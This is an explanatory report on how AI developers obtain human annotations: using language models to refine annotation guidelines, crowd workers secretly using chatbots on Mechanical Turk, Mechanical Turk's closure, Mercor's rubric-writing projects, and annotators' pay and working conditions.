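The GPT-4o results come from *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025). When a person revised the guidelines using a model's error report, F1 rose by 0.12, three times the gain the model achieved alone. The revisions improved results for some categories and worsened them for others. F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.51 for disease names that modify another noun, but fell from 0.42 to 0.07 for phrases that combine several diseases.

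*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested the newer models. Each model annotated ten documents, and the researchers' software found its most common kind of error. The model then explained the error, wrote a general rule with exceptions, and added the rule to the guidelines. The process repeated until the score stopped improving. On three medical datasets, the revisions typically raised the score on 100 new documents by only 0.01 to 0.03. The original human guidelines helped much more.

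In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo gave people and models the same guidelines for deciding what a short sentence reveals about its speaker. The goal was for characters in the app to say suitable things. For instance, "My grandchildren are playing a lot" implies an elderly speaker. GPT-4o suggested patterns it found in existing labels, and language experts turned the useful ones into rules. These rules raised GPT-4.1's average F1 over nine categories from 0.63 to 0.77.

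This test favours the rules, because annotators had used them to produce the correct answers. Even so, three of the four models did slightly worse with the detailed rules on "serious", which covers subjects such as death, illness and crime. On "child", no model scored above 0.45 with or without the rules. Using prompts based on these rules, the company now does in about three hours a job that took annotators about two weeks.

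Models can also learn from people's answers to a particular item. When Tamber and colleagues showed four models the human annotations of two earlier responses to the same request, average kappa between the models' judgements of leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71. Some of this rise may come from the models anchoring on the annotations, since they all read the same ones. Comparing the models' judgements with the researchers' own labels for 30 items is a better test. Showing the models annotations of the other response in a pair raised their average kappa with those labels from 0.45 to 0.54, while the human annotators' majority vote reached 0.62.

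### Which items should still go to people

The case for human annotation is strongest on questions of taste and social norms. In Skywork's agreement test, language models alone trailed unaided people by 13 points on subjective items but only 6 on objective ones. On the benchmarks, the project's language models beat its best reward model on tasks with checkable answers, but trailed it by 4 points in predicting people's choices on Chatbot Arena. For privacy, Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement helps define what a violation is, so even a more capable model would need information about what people find acceptable.

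Skywork's method is less suited to such questions than its results suggest, because it prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their item guidelines may leave out minority preferences. A developer who wants to record a 60-to-40 split should ask people for their own views, without giving them a model's guideline on which qualities to reward.

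Models with suitable tools can handle many maths, coding and factual questions. Liu and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on maths and code, because few annotators were experts in every topic. People are still useful when the model contradicts an existing label. Duolingo's annotators relabelled a sample with about two such conflicts for every item where the model and label agreed. The original annotators had often missed about half of the sentences that fitted a category, though the sample exaggerates the problem because it favours disputed items. People should also check some items where the model and label agree, since both can make the same mistake.

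The items used to test the whole system need the most independent human work. Annotators should answer them before seeing any model output, and the developer should keep them out of the examples that guide the models. The developer also needs annotators who follow the rules, because crowd annotators may use language models without saying so. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume that one human-verified comparison costs 50 cents, as much as ten labels from guided language models. At that price, 2,000 independent test items would cost $1,000 with one annotator each, or $3,000 with three.

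## The paid workforce, from Mechanical Turk to Mercor

Developers usually find annotators through a marketplace, where anyone who qualifies can pick up a task, or through a vendor that hires and supervises people for a particular project. In 2022, Anthropic got most of its comparisons from a marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon has since closed it, while vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor have grown.

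### Open tasks on Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 for small jobs that computers could not do, such as labelling pictures, transcribing audio or answering surveys. Customers, called requesters, posted tasks on an open list and usually paid a few cents for each. Annotators chose their own tasks and hours. UCLA Anderson Review cites an older estimate that their median earnings were $1.77 an hour.

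Requesters could restrict a task to annotators with certain qualifications. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), for example, limited a 2025 survey to people in the United States with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Requesters could also limit a task to "Master Workers", a group that Amazon designated.

Approval rates mattered because requesters paid only for work they accepted. They had 30 days to approve or reject each task before the system approved it automatically. If a job required an approval rate above 98%, an annotator needed more than 49 approved tasks to offset each rejection. A requester who rejected 20 of an annotator's tasks at five cents each would save one dollar, but the annotator would need more than 980 approvals to remain eligible for such jobs. Rejecting answers that differed from the majority would also give annotators a reason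 to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own.

*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes mass rejections of completed work and suspensions by faulty algorithms. Security checks could also ban people in the same household for sharing an internet address. Kauffman relied on Mechanical Turk for a full-time income and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, an advocacy group run by the platform's annotators.

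### Why Amazon closed it

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, announced the closure in late August and shut the service on 30 September. The closure also removed the public crowd from Ground Truth. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the remaining work, and annotators had until 30 November to check their payment settings.

Amazon's notice mentioned only "an assessment", and *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) confirms that AWS gave no specific reason for the closure. One proposed reason is that AI systems now do some of the simple tasks that once needed people (Abdullahi, 2026). Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into the service while rivals arrived and annotators left, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the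 human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). These explanations are compatible, but Amazon hasn't published the figures on active annotators or revenue that could test them. Pawloski also said that insurance and travel companies still used the service and were looking for replacements, which suggests that some demand remained.

The Next Web also linked the closure to a finding that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk annotators were using AI to do their tasks, but that figure comes from a much narrower experiment.

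### Annotators who use language models

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk annotators $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 people around 1 June 2023. To find out who had used a language model, they trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and summaries ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions.

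The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) more likely than not to be a model's work. When the researchers required a probability of at least 98%, 15 summaries (33%) remained. The range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the two thresholds, not a margin of error. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error extend from as low as 20% for the stricter threshold to as high as 61% for the looser one.

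The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. The classifier judged all five summaries that involved no pasting to be human-written. Of the 13 summaries with pasted text that overlapped little with the abstract, it attributed ten to a model, even at the stricter threshold. This is good evidence that many people used a chatbot for this task.

The figure does not carry over directly to comparisons. The researchers chose summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Choosing between two short responses takes one click, so pasting both into a chatbot first may take longer, and an annotator who doesn't care about the answer can click at random. Annotators have more reason to use a chatbot when the responses are long or technical, or when they must also write a justification, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Model use is also harder to detect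 in comparisons, because a bare choice of A or B leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

Later measurements vary widely:

| Date | Platform | Task | People | Estimated model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarise an abstract | 44 | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarise an abstract | 168 | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey with some written answers | 100 | Over 80% |
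| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey with some written answers | 150 | Under 10% |

The second row comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They also tested ways to reduce model use with another 720 people. Estimated use fell from 28% without any measures to 16% when they asked people directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking people afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 people whose summaries showed strong signs of model use, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

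The summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others did (40% versus 31%), but they were much more alike. Annotators' use of models might therefore help a developer who wants good summaries, but it would remove some of the variation in people's preferences that projects like PRISM and Community Alignment were meant to measure.

The 2025 figures come from Xu and Malkin's survey about privacy and drones. They counted a person as a user if a model seemed to have helped with at least one written answer, even if it only corrected the grammar. They inferred this mainly from copying, pasting and other browser activity, and had no confirmed cases to check their method against. The survey also differed from the summarising task, so the table doesn't establish a trend on either platform. However, the gap between the platforms in 2025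 is too large to be chance. Everyone in the survey had an approval rate above 98%, so requiring a high rate did not keep out people who used models.

Undisclosed model use can make the votes in a majority vote much less independent than they look. If a third of annotators secretly submit the same chatbot's answers, a random group of three will include at least two of them 26% of the time, and the chatbot's answer will then determine the label regardless of the third vote. If 80% of annotators do this, the chatbot's answer will determine 90% of the labels.

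Requesters who try to punish workers for using models can also punish honest workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey of researchers, reports that 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed answers from models, and that 17 of those 44 had rejected submissions. Yet many of the signs they relied on were subjective or impossible to verify.

### How Mercor organises a project

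A vendor can control access more closely than an open marketplace. According to *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), Mercor began in 2023 as an automated staffing agency for software engineers. In early 2024, Scale AI asked it for 1,200 engineers to produce training data. Mercor then entered the training-data business itself, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for Mercor and its competitors. Most of them used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Together with a description of Mercor's hiring by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service, their accounts show how a typical Mercor project runs:

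1. A candidate submits a CV and has a video interview of about 20 minutes with an AI interviewer, which asks about their experience. They can retake it up to three times. Some roles also have a written test.
2. A successful candidate signs a contract, passes a background check and installs monitoring software called Insightful.
3. The annotator joins a channel on the messaging service Slack with hundreds or thousands of others. Managers announce new tasks there, and people often rush to claim them before they run out.
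4. The annotator completes a task, which may take several hours, and sends it to other people for review.
5. Mercor delivers the finished batch to a developer that annotators know only as "the client".

Secrecy makes the work harder to do well. An annotator who doesn't know whether a response is for children or for lawyers has to guess what the developer would consider good. One annotator said that when annotators asked for guidance, a manager replied with a picture of a dog and the words "Use your judgment". In 2020, OpenAI's annotators could put such questions to the researchers who had written the guidelines.

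Insightful records working time to the second and can mark time as "unproductive", which may reduce the annotator's pay. Data companies say they need this software to count hours accurately and enforce their bans on AI use by annotators. But some annotators told Dzieza they switched it off and worked unpaid because they were afraid of exceeding the target time. If many annotators do this, the company's records will understate how long the tasks take, and managers may set the next target too low.

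Review also differs from the majority votes described earlier because the vendor passes one person's work to another, who checks or grades it, instead of giving several people the same blank item. This suits work that takes hours, because paying three people to do it separately would triple the cost. However, the reviewer sees the first person's answer and may anchor on it, or may know less about the subject. A business specialist who worked on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, reported that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. Managers discouraged appeals and advised the specialist to raise their average by completing more tasks.

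### From choosing a response to writing the criteria

Many of these projects now pay professionals to write rubrics instead of choosing the better response. Dzieza traces the change to developers' concern that training on people's grades produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but were unreliable. The wrong answer about US elections that Anthropic's reward model preferred is an example. Chatbots improved faster at programming because software could check whether code ran. Developers therefore turned to rubrics to provide similarly explicit tests in other fields.

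Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for the question "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?":

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives | 3 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a written demand before going to court | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions small claims court | 2 | No | Yes |

The reward is the share of points that a response earns:

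$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Response A earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75, and response B earns 5, or 0.63.

Unlike a comparison, the rubric records why A is better, and it can be used to score any number of new responses to the same question without further human work. But a mistake in the rubric can affect all of those scores. If the lawyer forgets to penalise invented laws, training can reward every response that invents one. The result also depends on how many points each item is worth. If mentioning small claims court were worth four points instead of two, B would win by seven points to six. The lawyer has to decide in advance how much each item matters, whereas in a comparison they could weigh the two actual responses against each other.

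Rubrics are also expensive. At $45 an hour, a rubric that takes three hours to write costs $135, as much as 18 ten-minute comparisons at the same rate. The extra cost makes sense if the developer will use the rubric to score thousands of responses during reinforcement learning, but not if it needs only a broad sample of people's preferences.

Annotators on these projects may also write the ideal response, or the reasoning that leads to it. Some have to write "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails. In the most elaborate projects, a team of professionals spends days inventing the emails, slides and financial forecasts of a fictional company. Another team then looks for tasks in this setting that the model can't do, and writes rubrics for them.

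Stumpers direct money towards a model's weaknesses, but they become harder to find as the model improves. A linguist told Dzieza that before their project ended, they went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at most, because the model could find the right papers on even obscure theories and languages.

Simpler judgements have not disappeared. One of the annotators Dzieza interviewed moved from writing rubrics to grading recorded conversations.

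### Advertised rates and actual pay

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In November, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported that platforms were recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. A year earlier, Bloomberg found contract rates of $20 to $185 at Mercor and up to $1,000 at Surge AI, according to a summary in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

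Mercor's reported figures imply that people on its platform earn an average of roughly $350 a week. Bloomberg reported that the company paid out more than $1.5 million a day, and a few months later Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Someone on $45 an hour would earn $350 in less than eight hours, so most people probably work few hours, receive low rates, or both.

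The hours are short partly because developers buy data in batches. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry might order a batch of work from chemists, then stop while it trains on the batch and tests the result. The annotators have no income during the pause. Llama 2's weekly batches followed a similar cycle. If the developer then asks for harder work, the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and the vendor may cut pay or demand faster work. One annotator's first Mercor project stopped after two days. A later project paid $8 an hour less for a harder task with the same time limit.

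In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Surge AI may dismiss people without telling them, so they log in to its platform and find no tasks.

Mercor replied to Dzieza that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. It attributed many complaints to people expecting the conditions of a full-time job. By March 2026, it faced three class-action lawsuits for classifying annotators as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to overtime or paid leave. Surge AI and Scale AI had faced similar suits, and Scale was settling.

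### A survey of US annotators

Lower-paid work remains common alongside these specialist jobs. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The report is by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

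| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay | $15 |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay while no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Find the standards for keeping their job completely clear | 14% |
| Have experienced a suspension | 31% |

Unpaid waiting can reduce hourly earnings considerably. The median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $435 at $15 an hour. With eight hours of unpaid waiting added, the effective rate falls to $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents said they waited more than eight hours.

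The organisations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and tested the questionnaire on union members. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages can't represent all US annotators. Both organisations also campaign for better conditions. Some figures are inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. In the published results on standards, "completely clear", "somewhat unclear" and "very unclear" add up to 100%, so people who found the standards mostly clear apparently had no good option.

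The survey is still useful evidence that these problems occur at many vendors, and annotators explained in interviews how they happen. One Telus annotator said they were paid for five minutes to check a video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours. On Outlier, a task could expire after an hour, and the annotator would then be paid nothing for it. Respondents also valued parts of the work, especially the flexible hours and being able to work from home while ill, disabled or caring for children.

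### Do poor conditions produce worse labels?

The evidence of harm to annotators is fairly direct, because they can report their own pay, unpaid hours and stress. Dzieza and the union researchers heard similar accounts from people at different companies. In the survey, 62% said their employer provided no mental health support, although many handled violent or disturbing material, as Sama's annotators had for OpenAI.

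The effect on labels is much less certain. More than half of the respondents with a time target said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally. If they mostly skip the longest items, those items may get fewer labels, or labels from annotators willing to rush. But the respondents were judging their own accuracy, and neither investigation compared labels produced under different conditions.

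Some accounts describe changes to the data itself. When Mercor cut one retail expert's target from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help write prompts that they couldn't answer. An annotator on Outlier had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't, which gives people a reason to record a doubtful failure as a real one. In late 2024, Google changed a rule so that raters who lacked the expertise for an item would rate the parts they understood instead of passing it on. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference required the opposite. These examples show how working conditions can affect labels, but not how often or by how much.

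OpenAI's 2020 project offers only indirect evidence about the effect of pay. It introduced hourly pay together with closer training and feedback, so the rise in labellers' agreement with researchers can't be attributed specifically to pay.

A vendor could measure the effect of time pressure by giving the same gold items to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, one with the usual time limit and one with twice as long. It would need about 3,000 answers from each group to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, or somewhat more if each person answered many items. At five minutes per answer and $15 an hour, annotator pay would total about $7,500. The gold items would have to include difficult cases, because a short time limit may not affect accuracy on easy ones.
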